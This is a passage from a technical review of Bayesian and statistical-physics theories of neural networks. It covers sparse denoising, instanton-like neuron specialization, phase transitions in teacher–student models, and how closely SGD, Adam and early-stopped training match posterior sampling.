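Doubling the number of active features almost quadruples this loss, but doubling the total number hardly changes it. If interference is what connects circuits, the number of circuits running at the same time matters much more than the total number in the network.

### Sparse denoising

In January 2026 Vaintrob reported an experiment, run with Lucas Teixeira, that trains a network on a task of this kind. The input has 3,072 coordinates, one for each feature. Two or three of them are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little Gaussian noise added to each. The network has to return the input without the noise, which amounts to rounding each coordinate to the nearest whole number. Its hidden layer has only 1,024 neurons, too few to give each feature its own.

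Two design choices make the task easier to analyse. Under ordinary squared error, returning zero everywhere is hard to beat because it is wrong on only two or three of 3,072 coordinates, so Vaintrob rebalanced the loss to discourage that answer. He also used the activation tanh(x)³ without biases, which reduces an input of 0.1 to 0.001 but an input of 1.5 only to 0.74. A neuron can thus remove small noise and interference while passing on a feature that is present.

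The network was trained on effectively unlimited data, and each neuron-feature pair was then plotted as a point showing the weight into the neuron and the weight back out. The points formed a large cluster near zero and a smaller one on each side, at input weights of about ±1.5. So each neuron responds strongly to some features and only very weakly to the rest. Within a cluster, the weights looked random.

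For comparison, Vaintrob trained a network with more neurons than features and the same total number of weights. It also developed clusters, but with almost no scatter. Its weights took just five values, up to small numerical errors. The scatter in the first network can't come from a finite training set, since both networks had unlimited data. He attributes it to what physicists call frustration.

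A system is frustrated if no arrangement minimizes the energy of all its local interactions at once. The standard example is three magnets at the corners of a triangle. Each magnet can point up or down, and each pair that points in opposite directions lowers the energy. At most two of the three pairs can be opposite, and six of the eight arrangements tie for the lowest energy. In a large triangular lattice, a huge number of arrangements tie, and most of them look disordered.

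The denoising network is in a similar position. Its 3,072 features would need mutually perpendicular directions to avoid interference, but a layer of 1,024 neurons allows only 1,024 such directions. Any 3,072 unit vectors in that space have overlaps with a root-mean-square size of at least 0.026. Once the overlaps reach this minimum, making some pairs more nearly perpendicular increases the overlap of others.

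Vaintrob's simplified theory implies that almost any random choice of which features each neuron reads is close to optimal. Once training has fixed this choice, some features share more neurons than others by chance. These differences shift the best value of each weight, much as impurities in a metal disturb the electrons moving through it. Physicists call such fixed randomness frozen or quenched noise, and in this network it arises from training.

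The experiment supports some of this account. Vaintrob reports that a random pattern explains the learned one well, based on random-graph statistics and a comparison of the losses of learned and random patterns. The theory also predicts Gaussian scatter within each cluster, but the two outer clusters had additional structure. He suspects that the network was barely large enough for the theory to apply. When he used a more common activation and loss, the weights formed several coupled groups that the simple theory doesn't describe.

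Work on related models also points to random patterns. *The Persian Rug* (2024) solves an autoencoder whose learned algorithm is insensitive to the fine details of its weights. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), every feature in that model affects its own output equally strongly, and its effects on other outputs are small and average to zero. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineered a trained network that computes many ReLU functions at once. Its weights resembled the random sparse codes that Hänni and co-authors proposed in 2024 for computation in superposition. The paper calls the match "suggestive rather than exact" because the earlier construction was for Boolean functions.

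None of these experiments measures emergent regularization. Vaintrob cites sparse denoising as a problem where one can work out the idea fully, but his January account only mentions the mean-field model that guided the work and doesn't derive an effective regularization strength. *Mean field sequence* says the work fits mean-field theory heuristically, with a small extension. Vaintrob later said the complete analysis was unpublished. In September 2026 he gave a talk, *Statistical theory of learning sparse structure*, on toy models trained on sparse data and on similar structure in the activations of language models. No paper deriving emergent regularization from the denoising model seems to have appeared.

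The clusters are consistent with the many-output calculation. The network has three outputs per neuron (D/N = 3), so its hidden weights should move far from a single Gaussian cloud, as they did. But the network was at a minimum of the loss rather than sampled from the posterior, and its weights might have clustered for other reasons.

A more direct test would train a circuit together with many others, then train it alone at several strengths of weight decay, keeping its share of the loss the same to rule out dilution. If one strength reproduced both the circuit's weights and its loss, the other circuits would be acting as a regularizer. If none did, their influence would have to include something else, such as the frozen noise in the denoising network.

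## Instantons and neuron specialization

Emergent regularization, if it exists, can make the corrections to infinite-width theory large but leaves them smooth. Premise 3 also rules out a separate solution that does not appear in the infinite-width theory or any of its corrections.

### A second minimum

Many of the posterior calculations above reduce to an integral of the form

Z = ∫ exp(−N S(x)) dx,

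where x describes the state of the network, for example through its kernel. Expanding S around its lowest minimum produces the series in 1/N.

Suppose S has a second minimum, equally wide but higher by Δ. Its weight is e^(−NΔ) times that of the lowest minimum. With Δ = 0.1 and N = 10, this ratio is 0.37, so the second minimum holds 27% of the total probability. At N = 1,000, the ratio is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Like any term of the form e^(−cN), this weight contributes nothing to a 1/N series. A separate solution with this kind of weight is called an instanton.

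An instanton with a weight of 10⁻⁴⁴ does no harm, but training data can change the weight. Suppose the second solution fits the data better and gains 0.02 in log-probability for each training example. The ratio becomes

exp(0.02 P − 0.1 N).

At width N = 1,000, the second solution has 0.005% of the probability with 4,500 examples, 12% with 4,900, 88% with 5,100 and 99.995% with 5,500. The series around the first solution stays regular throughout, so the switch can't be detected from any of its terms. Doubling the width to 2,000 with the same 5,500 examples makes the first solution more probable again, by a factor of e⁹⁰.

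Helias and colleagues describe such switches as phase transitions in which the number of examples plays the role that temperature plays in melting ice. One solution has lower energy because it fits the data better, while the other has higher entropy because more weight settings produce it. Adding data shifts the balance towards the solution that fits better.

Physicists also use the word "instanton" for a path by which a system tunnels from one minimum to another, which they use to calculate the crossing time. Under noisy training, this time depends on the barrier between the minima, whereas each minimum's share of the probability depends on their difference in height. If two minima are equally deep and the barrier between them is 0.05 high, each has half the probability, but the typical crossing time at N = 1,000 contains a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge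 that Langevin training may diffuse slowly or meet entropy barriers, which are narrow passages that random motion rarely finds, but they report good evidence that it reaches equilibrium in practice for quantities such as a network's outputs. Below, "instanton" refers only to the share of probability.

Vaintrob draws an analogy between instantons and specialization in neural networks, where a circuit depends on one neuron or a handful of neurons, with no redundancy. The usual infinite-width techniques instead assume that a great many interchangeable neurons do each job. He considers the resemblance to instantons close, but he doesn't derive it.

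### The prior cost of a target

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how many examples a Bayesian network needs to learn a target and which arrangement of neurons learns it. They measure difficulty by the prior probability that the network gets the target right, as Vaintrob and Hänni do with reduced entropy. They measure success by the alignment, the projection of the network's output onto the target, which equals 1 for a perfect match.

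Let e^(−C) be the prior probability that a random network has an alignment near 1. The posterior's data factor, exp(−squared errors/2κ), is never above 1, so the posterior probability of good alignment is at most e^(−C)/Z, where Z is the prior average of that factor. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(−Pk/2κ), where k is the mean squared error of a random network on one example. Good alignment can therefore be likely only if

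P ≥ 2κC/k.

If the labels and the random outputs both have variance 1, k is about 2 and the condition becomes P ≥ κC. With κ = 1, the network needs about C examples. As κ goes to zero, the bound becomes trivial. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that an effective ridge then replaces κ, but do not prove it.

Computing C exactly is possible for one hidden layer and intractable for most other architectures. They therefore compare a few patterns from earlier work and pick the cheapest:

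- Gaussian process: a neuron keeps the distribution it has under the prior, given the layer below. This is lazy learning.
- Gaussian feature learning: all neurons stay Gaussian with mean zero, but their variance along one feature grows by a factor D.
- Specialization: a neuron's input settles near a fixed non-zero multiple of one feature.

Minimizing over a list of patterns can only overestimate C, but C gives a lower bound on P. The result is therefore an estimate of how P scales, not a bound in either direction, and only experiments can support it.

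### Costs for a cubic target

This example uses a network with one hidden layer and standard scaling. Its activation is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. The input x has d coordinates, which are independent standard Gaussians. The target, z³ − 3z, depends on the input only through z = w*·x, where w* is a fixed unit vector. We define the penalty for a pattern as the amount by which it lowers the log-probability of the weights, and we drop constant factors throughout.

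If all neurons are lazy, each has random input weights of variance 1/d, so its overlap w·w* with the relevant direction is about 1/√d. The component of its activation along the cubic target is proportional to the cube of this overlap, about d^(−3/2). The network sums N of these components, multiplied by the output weights and divided by √N, and the result must have size 1. This requires the squared output weights to sum to at least N divided by the sum of the squared components, which is N/(N × d⁻³) = d³. Since output weights have prior variance 1, their negative log prior probability is about d³.

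Alternatively, suppose M neurons specialize, each with an overlap of about 1. The overlap has prior variance 1/d, so a value of 1 costs about d per neuron, or Md in total. Each specialized neuron now has a component of order 1 along the target, and an output weight of √N/M on each of the M neurons produces an output of size 1. The squares of these output weights add up to N/M. The total cost is

Md + N/M,

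which is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it equals 2√(Nd).

Gaussian feature learning has a penalty of about D per neuron, or ND in total. It multiplies the squared components by D³, so the penalty for the output weights is (d/D)³ instead of d³.

| Pattern | Cost | Best choice at d = 100, N = 10,000 | Cost there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | d³ | – | 1,000,000 |
| Gaussian feature learning | ND + (d/D)³ | D ≈ 4 | about 55,000 |
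| Specialization | Md + N/M | M = 10 | 2,000 |

Ten neurons out of 10,000 therefore reduce the cost by a factor of 500. Their output weights are √N/M = 10 times the typical size, while the other 9,990 neurons look the same as before training.

The lazy pattern is favored only when √(Nd) exceeds d³, which requires N above roughly d⁵. (One caption in the paper swaps N and d in this condition, but the two expressions being compared and the paper's appendix agree on d⁵.) For d = 100, that is ten billion neurons. An ordinary network learning this target is therefore far from the fixed-kernel limit, even though the difference is visible in only 0.1% of its neurons.

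The calculation also makes the analogy with instantons more definite. The prior probability that a random network aligns with the target through specialization is roughly e^(−2√(Nd)), up to a constant in the exponent. At fixed d this shrinks faster than any power of 1/N, so a 1/N series around the Gaussian process cannot capture it. Yet for every N well below d⁵ it is far larger than e^(−d³), the probability of aligning by the lazy route. Premise 3 therefore fails for this target at all practical widths.

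### The landscape of a single neuron

For one hidden layer, Rubin and colleagues can calculate what the neurons look like in those rare random networks that align with the target. Let β be a neuron's overlap w·w*. Its probability is proportional to exp(−(d/2) S(β)), with

S(β) = β² − c × (β²/(3 + 2β²))³.

The first term comes from the prior. The second favors neurons that help produce the target, and c grows with the required alignment.

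For small c, the only minimum is at β = 0. Setting the derivative to zero shows that two more minima, one for each sign of β, appear at c = 64. Their height is 0.5 when they first appear and falls to that of the central minimum at c = 81, where β = ±√3. At c = 77, their height is about 0.14. With d = 100, the exponential factor is then e^(−7), so about one neuron in a thousand sits in an outer minimum, consistent with the estimate of ten specialized neurons out of 10,000. Each neuron's distribution therefore contains its own instanton, with d playing the role of N.

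To test these predictions, Rubin and colleagues ran Langevin training on 300 networks at a time. With N = d = 40 and 1,600 examples, the measured distribution of overlaps closely followed the calculated one. As they increased N and d together, the number of examples needed to reach an alignment of 0.1, which marks only the start of learning, grew in proportion to d, consistent with the predicted √(Nd) scaling. When they held d at 40 and widened the hidden layer, the number of specialized neurons grew in proportion to √(N/d).

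In that last experiment, a neuron counted as specialized if its overlap exceeded three standard deviations of the prior. Up to 2.7 of every 1,000 lazy neurons would pass this threshold by chance. But the number of such false positives would grow as N, while the measured count grew as √N.

The list of patterns also reproduced a known result for convolutional networks with a linear target. When the width, the number of input windows and the window size grow in proportion, the lazy pattern needs about d examples and the learned patterns need about d^(3/4), as Ringel and colleagues had found with a mean-field calculation. In that case Gaussian feature learning and specialization need the same amount of data, so we cannot always tell which of them a network uses from how much data it needs.

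### A second hidden layer

With two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, specialized neurons can appear in either layer. In one pattern for the same cubic target, the first layer stays lazy and a few neurons in the second layer specialize on w*·x. The penalty for this is 2√(N₂d), as in the shallower network, and doesn't depend on N₁.

In the other pattern, M neurons of the first layer specialize on w*·x, and every neuron of the second layer acquires a slight bias towards the full cubic target. Rubin and colleagues call this collective bias magnetization. If its squared size is b/N₂ per neuron, the cost has three terms:

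Md + N₁b/M + N₂/b.

Their product is N₁N₂d whatever M and b are, so the sum is smallest when all three are equal, at 3(N₁N₂d)^(1/3).

For d = 100 and N₂ = 10,000, the pattern with the lazy first layer has a penalty of 2,000 at any N₁. The pattern with magnetization has a penalty of about 1,400 at N₁ = 100 and about 6,500 at N₁ = 10,000. Widening the first layer should therefore move the specialized neurons from the first layer to the second.

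Rubin and colleagues observed this move in networks with d = N₂ = 10, trained on 400 examples. As N₁ grew, the number of specialized neurons in the first layer at first rose in proportion to the cube root of N₁/d, as predicted. Beyond a certain width, neurons in the second layer specialized on the linear feature and the first layer approached its prior distribution. These networks are tiny, but the result suggests that a narrow network's mechanism can't always be inferred from a wider one. When all the widths grow in proportion to d, both patterns need a number of examples proportional to d, so the data requirement would not show which one the network uses.

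### Attention heads and ReLU neurons

Specialization can also involve a whole attention head, the unit of a transformer that determines which tokens to draw on. Rubin and colleagues studied a single attention layer with H heads, reading T tokens of d coordinates each. The target was a sum over pairs of tokens, with each term multiplying one coordinate of one token by two coordinates of the other. The cost is about Td³ for lazy heads, but falls to about √(HTd³) if a few heads enlarge the one attention weight that connects the relevant coordinates. For T = 720, d = 8 and H = 2, this reduces the cost from about 370,000 to about 860.

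They trained such layers with two heads, d = 8 or 16, and 350 to 1,000 examples. The alignments for different context lengths fell on a single curve when plotted against P/√(Td³). Doubling the context length thus raised the data requirement by a factor of about 1.4, whereas lazy learning would have doubled it. They chose the specialized pattern partly because they had seen it in trained layers, so the experiment tests the predicted scaling more than their ability to predict the mechanism.

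ReLU networks can also specialize by giving one neuron larger input weights. This helps little with an error-function activation, which levels off at 1, but a ReLU's output grows in proportion to its input, so one neuron can replace several. If a single neuron has an overlap of size μ, the quantity to minimize is dμ² + N/μ², which is the earlier formula with μ² in place of M. The minimum is again 2√(Nd), now at μ = (N/d)^(1/4). For d = 100 and N = 10,000, the network could use ten specialized neurons of ordinary size or one about three times as large.

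Neither arrangement has a lower penalty, so Rubin and colleagues trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy on the parity of two noisy ±1 coordinates to see which arrangement appears. A finite number of neurons specialized, and their overlap grew with width as (N/d)^(1/4). The lazy penalty for this easier target is about d², so specialization has the lower penalty up to widths of about d³, or a million neurons for d = 100.

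This shows why the width-robust theorem assumes bounded activations. With a ReLU, the number of important neurons can stay fixed while N grows, and each becomes more extreme.

### An equilibrium specialization transition

In the examples so far, a few neurons represent one feature. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, consider targets with as many features as the network has neurons. A random "teacher" network with one hidden layer generates the labels, and a "student" of the same shape learns from them by drawing its weights from the posterior. The student's prior is the distribution that generated the teacher's weights, so no other method can predict better on average. The width N grows in proportion to d, and the number of examples P grows in proportion to the number of weights, which scales as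 d².

With few examples, the student imitates the teacher by learning certain combinations of its weights, without copying any individual neuron. The student's error doesn't depend on whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase. Beyond a critical number of examples, a sizeable fraction of the student's neurons align with individual teacher neurons, and the error falls below that of the universal solution.

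Counting unknowns explains why there are two phases. With d = 150 and N = 75, the quadratic part of the teacher's function has about 11,000 coefficients and the cubic part about 574,000. With tens of thousands of examples, the student can learn the quadratic part directly but not the cubic one. However, the teacher has only 75 × 150 = 11,250 hidden weights, which determine the function at every order. The student can therefore learn the cubic and higher parts only by finding those weights. Until then, those parts act like label noise. A tanh teacher's function has no quadratic part, so the student's error stays flat as examples are added and then drops suddenly at the transition.

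Teacher neurons with larger output weights affect the labels more, and the student aligns with them first. If the output weights take four values, ±1.34 and ±0.45, there are two transitions, one for each magnitude. A continuous range of output weights produces an endless sequence of transitions. If all the output weights are equal, nearly all the neurons specialize together.

For some activations, both solutions exist over a range of P, and one of them is only a local optimum. Its share of the posterior is exponentially small until the number of examples passes the transition. This is the static picture from the start of the section, at the scale of a whole layer. (Whether an algorithm can find the specialized solution is another matter, and Barbier and colleagues report evidence that it can be hard.)

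As an exception, the student never specializes if the activation is z², all output weights are equal, and the prior is Gaussian. The function is then the sum of (wᵢ·x)² over the neurons, which doesn't change if we rotate the neurons into one another, for example by replacing w₁ and w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2. A Gaussian prior also gives the rotated versions the same probability, so the student can't identify the teacher's neurons from any amount of data. Almost any other activation, or a prior that allows only weights of ±1, breaks this symmetry.

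Sampling near the teacher's weights gave errors that agreed very well with the predictions. But Barbier and colleagues do not expect their formulas to be exact, because the derivation combines heuristic methods and treats the outputs as jointly Gaussian.

### Symmetry breaking during training

Gradient descent breaks symmetries too, and for linear networks Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved its course exactly. Vaintrob suggests that exact predictions for specialized networks will need an analysis of this kind. The simplest case is a network with one hidden neuron and one input, f(x) = abx, which has to learn the function sx. Flipping the signs of both a and b changes nothing, and at a = b = 0 the slope of the error is zero. If both weights start at the same small positive value, the product u = ab obeys

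du/dt = 2u(s − u).

At first u grows exponentially from near zero, then it levels off at s. The time to reach s/2 from a starting value u₀ is ln((s − u₀)/u₀)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, this is 3.5 for s = 1 and 6.2 for s = 0.5. Strong features therefore emerge before weak ones, and each appears abruptly after a plateau.

The order resembles that of Barbier and colleagues' transitions, but the cause is different. Their student aligns with strong features first because identifying them takes fewer examples, whereas here the data are fixed and training time increases. The network also moves away from a flat point rather than crossing a barrier, and making u₀ ten times smaller delays this departure by only about 1.2 units of time for s = 1. A sudden drop in a training curve is therefore not evidence of an instanton.

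### Specialization within larger mean-field theories

One could object that infinite-width theory, suitably enlarged, already includes specialization. The cost calculation gives this objection real support. Under mean-field scaling, the output is divided by N, so the M specialized neurons need output weights of N/M and the total cost becomes

Md + N²/M.

The best number of specialized neurons is M = N/√d. With d = 100, a tenth of all neurons specialize, and this fraction stays the same as N goes to infinity. The limiting distribution of neurons therefore has separate clusters, which the self-consistent equations for that distribution can describe.

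At a fixed ridge, the penalty for this arrangement is 2N√d, or 200,000 at N = 10,000, compared with 2,000 under standard scaling. Rubin and colleagues conclude that standard scaling needs less data in this setting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to mean-field scaling, which normally uses a ridge that shrinks like 1/N. They acknowledge that their bound may be too weak to be informative with such a ridge.

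The objection also has some support under standard scaling. The formula for S(β) comes from large-deviation theory, which calculates the probabilities of rare events, and it treats neurons as independent given c. Rubin and colleagues also show that its equations are nearly the same as those of the adaptive-kernel theories, and exactly the same for κ → 0 and perfect alignment. A 1/N series around the Gaussian process therefore cannot capture specialization, but some theories that describe one neuron at a time can.

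Such theories are least reliable when very few neurons specialize. With N close to d, the expected number is about one. If it were exactly one and the neurons were independent, 37% of networks would have no specialized neuron and would represent the cubic target poorly. The neurons must therefore compensate for one another, which a fixed c does not allow. The close match at N = d = 40 doesn't rule out this compensation, because it concerns a distribution collected from 300 networks. The problem disappears when ten specialized neurons are expected, because the chance of having none is then only 0.005%.

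Barbier and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. Their solution contains an integral over large matrices, which they take as a sign that no description of single neurons in an average background captures the problem. A standard mean-field method, which involves removing one neuron and studying how the rest respond, should therefore not be exact.

Specialized neurons also matter for explaining a particular network. In the ReLU example with 10,000 neurons, one neuron supplies about 0.001 of the prior variance along the target and all the lazy neurons together supply about 0.0001, so deleting that neuron would remove most of what the network has learned. A theory of the limiting distribution might predict that such a neuron exists and how large it is, but someone would still have to find it in the weights. For targets that combine many features in superposition, there is no such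 prediction yet, since Rubin and colleagues leave interactions between features to future work.

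## Whether trained networks are distributed like posterior samples

Rubin and colleagues tested their predictions about specialized neurons mostly with Langevin training, and Barbier and colleagues studied students drawn from the posterior. To apply these results to a network trained with SGD or Adam, we need premise 4, that trained networks are distributed like posterior draws. The premise could hold for the functions that training finds but fail for the weights, so we need separate evidence for each.

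### Why Langevin training samples the posterior

Take a network with a single weight θ and a training objective E(θ). One step of Langevin training is

θ ← θ − η E′(θ) + √(2ηT) × (standard Gaussian noise),

where η is the learning rate and T is the temperature. Over many runs, the weights form a cloud with density p(θ). The slope moves probability downhill at a rate p × E′, and the noise moves it from crowded places to empty ones at a rate T × p′. The cloud stops changing when these flows cancel, which happens when T p′ = −p E′. The solution is p ∝ e^(−E/T). Now choose

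E = ½ × (sum of squared training errors) + (T/2σ²) × (sum of squared weights).

Then e^(−E/T) is exactly the posterior with ridge κ = T and prior variance σ². The result holds for any architecture and width if the steps are very small and training runs long enough.

The weight decay has to match the noise. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives a mapping in which each layer's prior variance is the temperature divided by that layer's weight decay. Doubling the noise without changing the weight decay therefore doubles both the prior variance and the ridge. If the input weights have prior variance 1/d and the output weights have prior variance 1, the input weights need d times as much weight decay as the output weights. Practitioners usually apply the same weight decay to all layers, which corresponds to a different prior.

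### What minibatch SGD changes

SGD is noisy too, because each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out when this noise can replace the artificial noise of Langevin training. They assume that, near a minimum, the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and the loss is a quadratic that curves upwards in every direction.

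Consider a direction in which the average loss has curvature a and the gradients of single examples have variance c. With batches of B examples, SGD settles into a Gaussian cloud whose variance in that direction is

ηc / (2Ba),

while the posterior variance for P examples is 1/(Pa). The two agree in every direction only if c is the same in every direction. But gradient noise in neural networks tends to be strongest where the loss is steepest, as Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. If c is exactly proportional to a, the curvature cancels and the cloud is round, however elongated the posterior is.

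Suppose there are two directions, one with a = c = 100 and the other with a = c = 1. For each method, the table uses the learning rate that brings it closest to the posterior by Mandt and colleagues' criterion. The last column shows a method that divides each gradient component by its standard deviation, roughly as Adam does.

| Direction | Posterior variance | SGD | Rescaled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
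| Steep | 0.01/P | 0.02/P | 0.018/P |
| Flat | 1/P | 0.02/P | 0.18/P |

Even at the best learning rate, SGD's variance along the flat direction is fifty times too small. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation of its noise removes part of the error, and dividing by the variance would make SGD match the posterior exactly. Mandt and colleagues prove that multiplying by the inverse of the full noise covariance matrix gives an exact match for any quadratic bowl, but that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights.

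Their experiments, on models such as linear and logistic regression, support the formulas. Neural networks with more weights than training examples violate the assumption about curvature, because the loss is completely flat in many directions. The assumption of constant noise can also fail. If a network fits every example exactly, every single-example gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stops at whichever solution it has reached. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows this in networks that learn from a linear teacher. Without label noise, the strength of the main learned component ended at the same value in every run, as it does under plain gradient descent. With label noise, its distribution resembled an equilibrium distribution for a while, but according to the paper it probably shrinks to a point eventually too.

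Some experiments also suggest that gradient noise is heavy-tailed rather than Gaussian, with occasional very large jumps. Huang and Deng describe a continuing dispute over the cause. One candidate they mention for language models is that a few words are common and most are rare. They also emphasize that SGD can reach a steady state in which probability keeps circulating, like water in a stirred cup. The distribution of weights then stays the same, but no energy function E gives both that distribution and the motion.

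Finite steps change the objective. On a quadratic loss ½aθ², a step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηa, whereas moving continuously for a time η would multiply it by e^(−ηa). To leading order, the discrete step matches continuous motion with the slightly larger curvature a + ηa²/2. This is the curvature of

loss + (η/4) × (squared length of the gradient),

which is the general first-order formula that Huang and Deng give for full-batch training. A larger learning rate therefore adds a penalty on steep regions that appears in neither the prior nor the likelihood.

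Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter in practice. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) drops the continuous approximation and tracks the distribution of weights through the discrete updates. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) cites evidence that continuous equations can describe SGD accurately even at ordinary learning rates, if the gradient noise is large enough relative to the gradient. But the noise in those equations depends on position and direction in weight space, so their accuracy is not evidence that trained networks are distributed like posterior samples.

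Early stopping produces another distribution. If gradient descent trains only the output layer of an infinitely wide network for a time t, we can compare the trained network with the posterior whose ridge is κ = 1/t. The results depend on λt, where λ is the kernel's eigenvalue in a given direction.

| λt | Learned when stopped | Learned by the posterior | Variance left when stopped | Variance left in the posterior |
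|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 82% | 91% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% | almost 0 | 9% |

Early stopping affects the average prediction much as a ridge penalty does. But the predictions of early-stopped networks vary much less than those of posterior samples, so their spread understates the posterior's uncertainty.

### Fitting one equation with two weights

Gradient descent without noise can sample a posterior if its starting points are random. Suppose a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to fit a single example, with input (2, 1) and label 1. The solutions form the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 in the plane of weights.

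The starting points follow a standard Gaussian. The gradient of the squared error is a multiple of (2, 1), which is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so gradient descent moves each starting point straight to the nearest solution without changing its position along the line. The end points therefore have mean (0.4, 0.2) and variance 1 along the line.

The zero-noise posterior is the standard Gaussian prior restricted to that line. Its mean is (0.4, 0.2), the point on the line nearest the origin, and its variance along the line is 1. Gradient descent thus yields exactly the posterior.

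Now replace gradient descent by sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its slope. Adam does this if we switch off its running averages, because dividing a slope by the square root of its square leaves the sign. The slopes for w₁ and w₂ always have the same sign here, so every starting point moves along (1, 1) until it meets the line. The end points are

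w₁ = 1/3 + (a − b)/3 and w₂ = 1/3 − 2(a − b)/3,

where (a, b) is the starting point. Their mean is (1/3, 1/3) and their variance along the line is 10/9. For the new input (0, 1), the posterior predicts 0.2 on average and sign descent predicts 0.33. Both methods start from the same distribution and fit the training example perfectly, so the difference comes entirely from the optimizer.

Even gradient descent matches the posterior only if the starting variance equals the prior variance. With a starting variance of 4, its end points have variance 4 along the line, while the posterior still has variance 1. Adding Langevin noise with T = 0.001, and the matching weight decay, corrects this slowly. The network fits its example within about one unit of time, but the variance along the line is

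1 + 3e^(−0.002t),

which is still 3.5 at t = 100 and falls to 1.4 at t = 1,000. If the noise goes to zero before the time goes to infinity, the variance stays at 4. In the opposite order, it becomes 1. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a general warning that these two limits need not commute, so noiseless training can end in a different distribution from the zero-noise posterior.

### Training every layer

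The argument about two weights carries over to an infinitely wide network if training changes only the output layer, because the output is then linear in the trained weights. With f₀ again standing for the initial outputs, training ends at

f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀),

where the correction uses the same kernel K that describes the random initial function. This match is what makes the result a draw from the posterior.

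If all the layers train, the initial function still has covariance K, the NNGP kernel, but training corrects it using the NTK, so the trained networks are generally not distributed like posterior samples.

In the ReLU network with inputs of ±1 coordinates, the average predictions under the posterior and under gradient descent can differ by a factor of two, even at infinite width. With one hidden layer and learning rates proportional to each weight's prior variance, the NNGP kernel and the NTK both equal 0.16 for two inputs that agree in exactly half their coordinates. For identical inputs, the NNGP kernel is 0.5 and the NTK is 1, since the hidden weights contribute another 0.5. After training on one example with label 1, the average prediction at an input that agrees with it in half the coordinates is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32 under the posterior and 0.16/1 = 0.16 under gradient descent on all layers.

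*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* reports that the outputs of many wide networks trained from different initializations closely followed the NTK formulas, while the NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different.

*Connecting NTK and NNGP* (Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) shows that an infinitely wide network trained with Langevin dynamics at low temperature T learns in two phases. At first, the error is much larger than the noise and weight decay, so the network follows the NTK and fits its training set in a time that doesn't depend on T. After that, the remaining gradient is about as small as the noise and weight decay. The weights then move among solutions for a time of order 1/T, and the network eventually reaches the NNGP posterior.

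In the ReLU example, the average prediction would first settle near 0.16 and end near 0.32, although Avidan and colleagues find that the approach to equilibrium may not be steady. Test error can rise or fall during the second phase, depending on the activation, the initial variance and the weight decay. A network that trains without added noise and stops once it fits the data goes through only the first phase, so even in the lazy regime, the NTK is the appropriate theory for it.

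### Counting the functions that training finds

The differences could still be minor on real data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) measured them by estimating how often SGD and Bayesian sampling each arrive at a given function. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits using 10,000 images. They defined a function as the list of labels the network gives to 100 test images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

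They trained a million networks from random starts, stopping each once it classified the whole training set correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They also drew a million samples from the NNGP posterior and turned the outputs into labels. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results from each method, and their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

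Correlations were similar with Adam and other optimizers, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. The agreement became tighter with more training data. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for functions that generalize well comes mainly from the architecture, and that the optimizer has a smaller effect.

The NTK matched SGD less well than the posterior did, even though the NTK is a theory of gradient descent. Only 66% of the SGD runs found a function that appeared in ten million NTK samples. Mingard and colleagues suspect that this is because the NTK assumes infinitely small steps.

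The figure of 10³⁰ makes the agreement look more remarkable than it is. Mingard and colleagues observed that the networks' errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the error rates of single images. Two methods will then assign similar probabilities to most functions if they tend to misclassify the same few images. Mingard and colleagues could not check the agreement directly on much larger test sets, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs required.

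In the discussion under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a blog post explaining this work, one critic objects that the benchmark is an infinite-width Gaussian process, which cannot learn features, while SGD can learn them even at infinite width under a suitable scaling. So even if the two give similar results on easy tasks, they might not on harder ones. MNIST is a particularly weak test because a fixed kernel can learn it.

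A member of the research team replied that they use the Gaussian process only to estimate how much of weight space each function occupies. He argued that freezing random hidden layers and sampling only the output layer gives the same distribution of functions as sampling all the weights, at both finite and infinite width. In his view, features let a narrow network express the function at all but don't make it generalize better.

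The claim about freezing is correct for infinite width under standard scaling, but not in general. Suppose two hidden layers, A and B, are equally likely under the prior, and that 10% of output weights fit the training set with A but only 1% do with B. If we freeze a random hidden layer and then draw output weights until they fit, we get A half the time, whereas A's posterior probability is 10/11, or 91%. This reweighting is how a Bayesian network learns features, and Pleiss and Cunningham found that it improves the predictions of narrow networks. The member of the team said that he would accept his conclusion only after a rigorous comparison between finite posterior samples and SGD.

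### Cold posteriors

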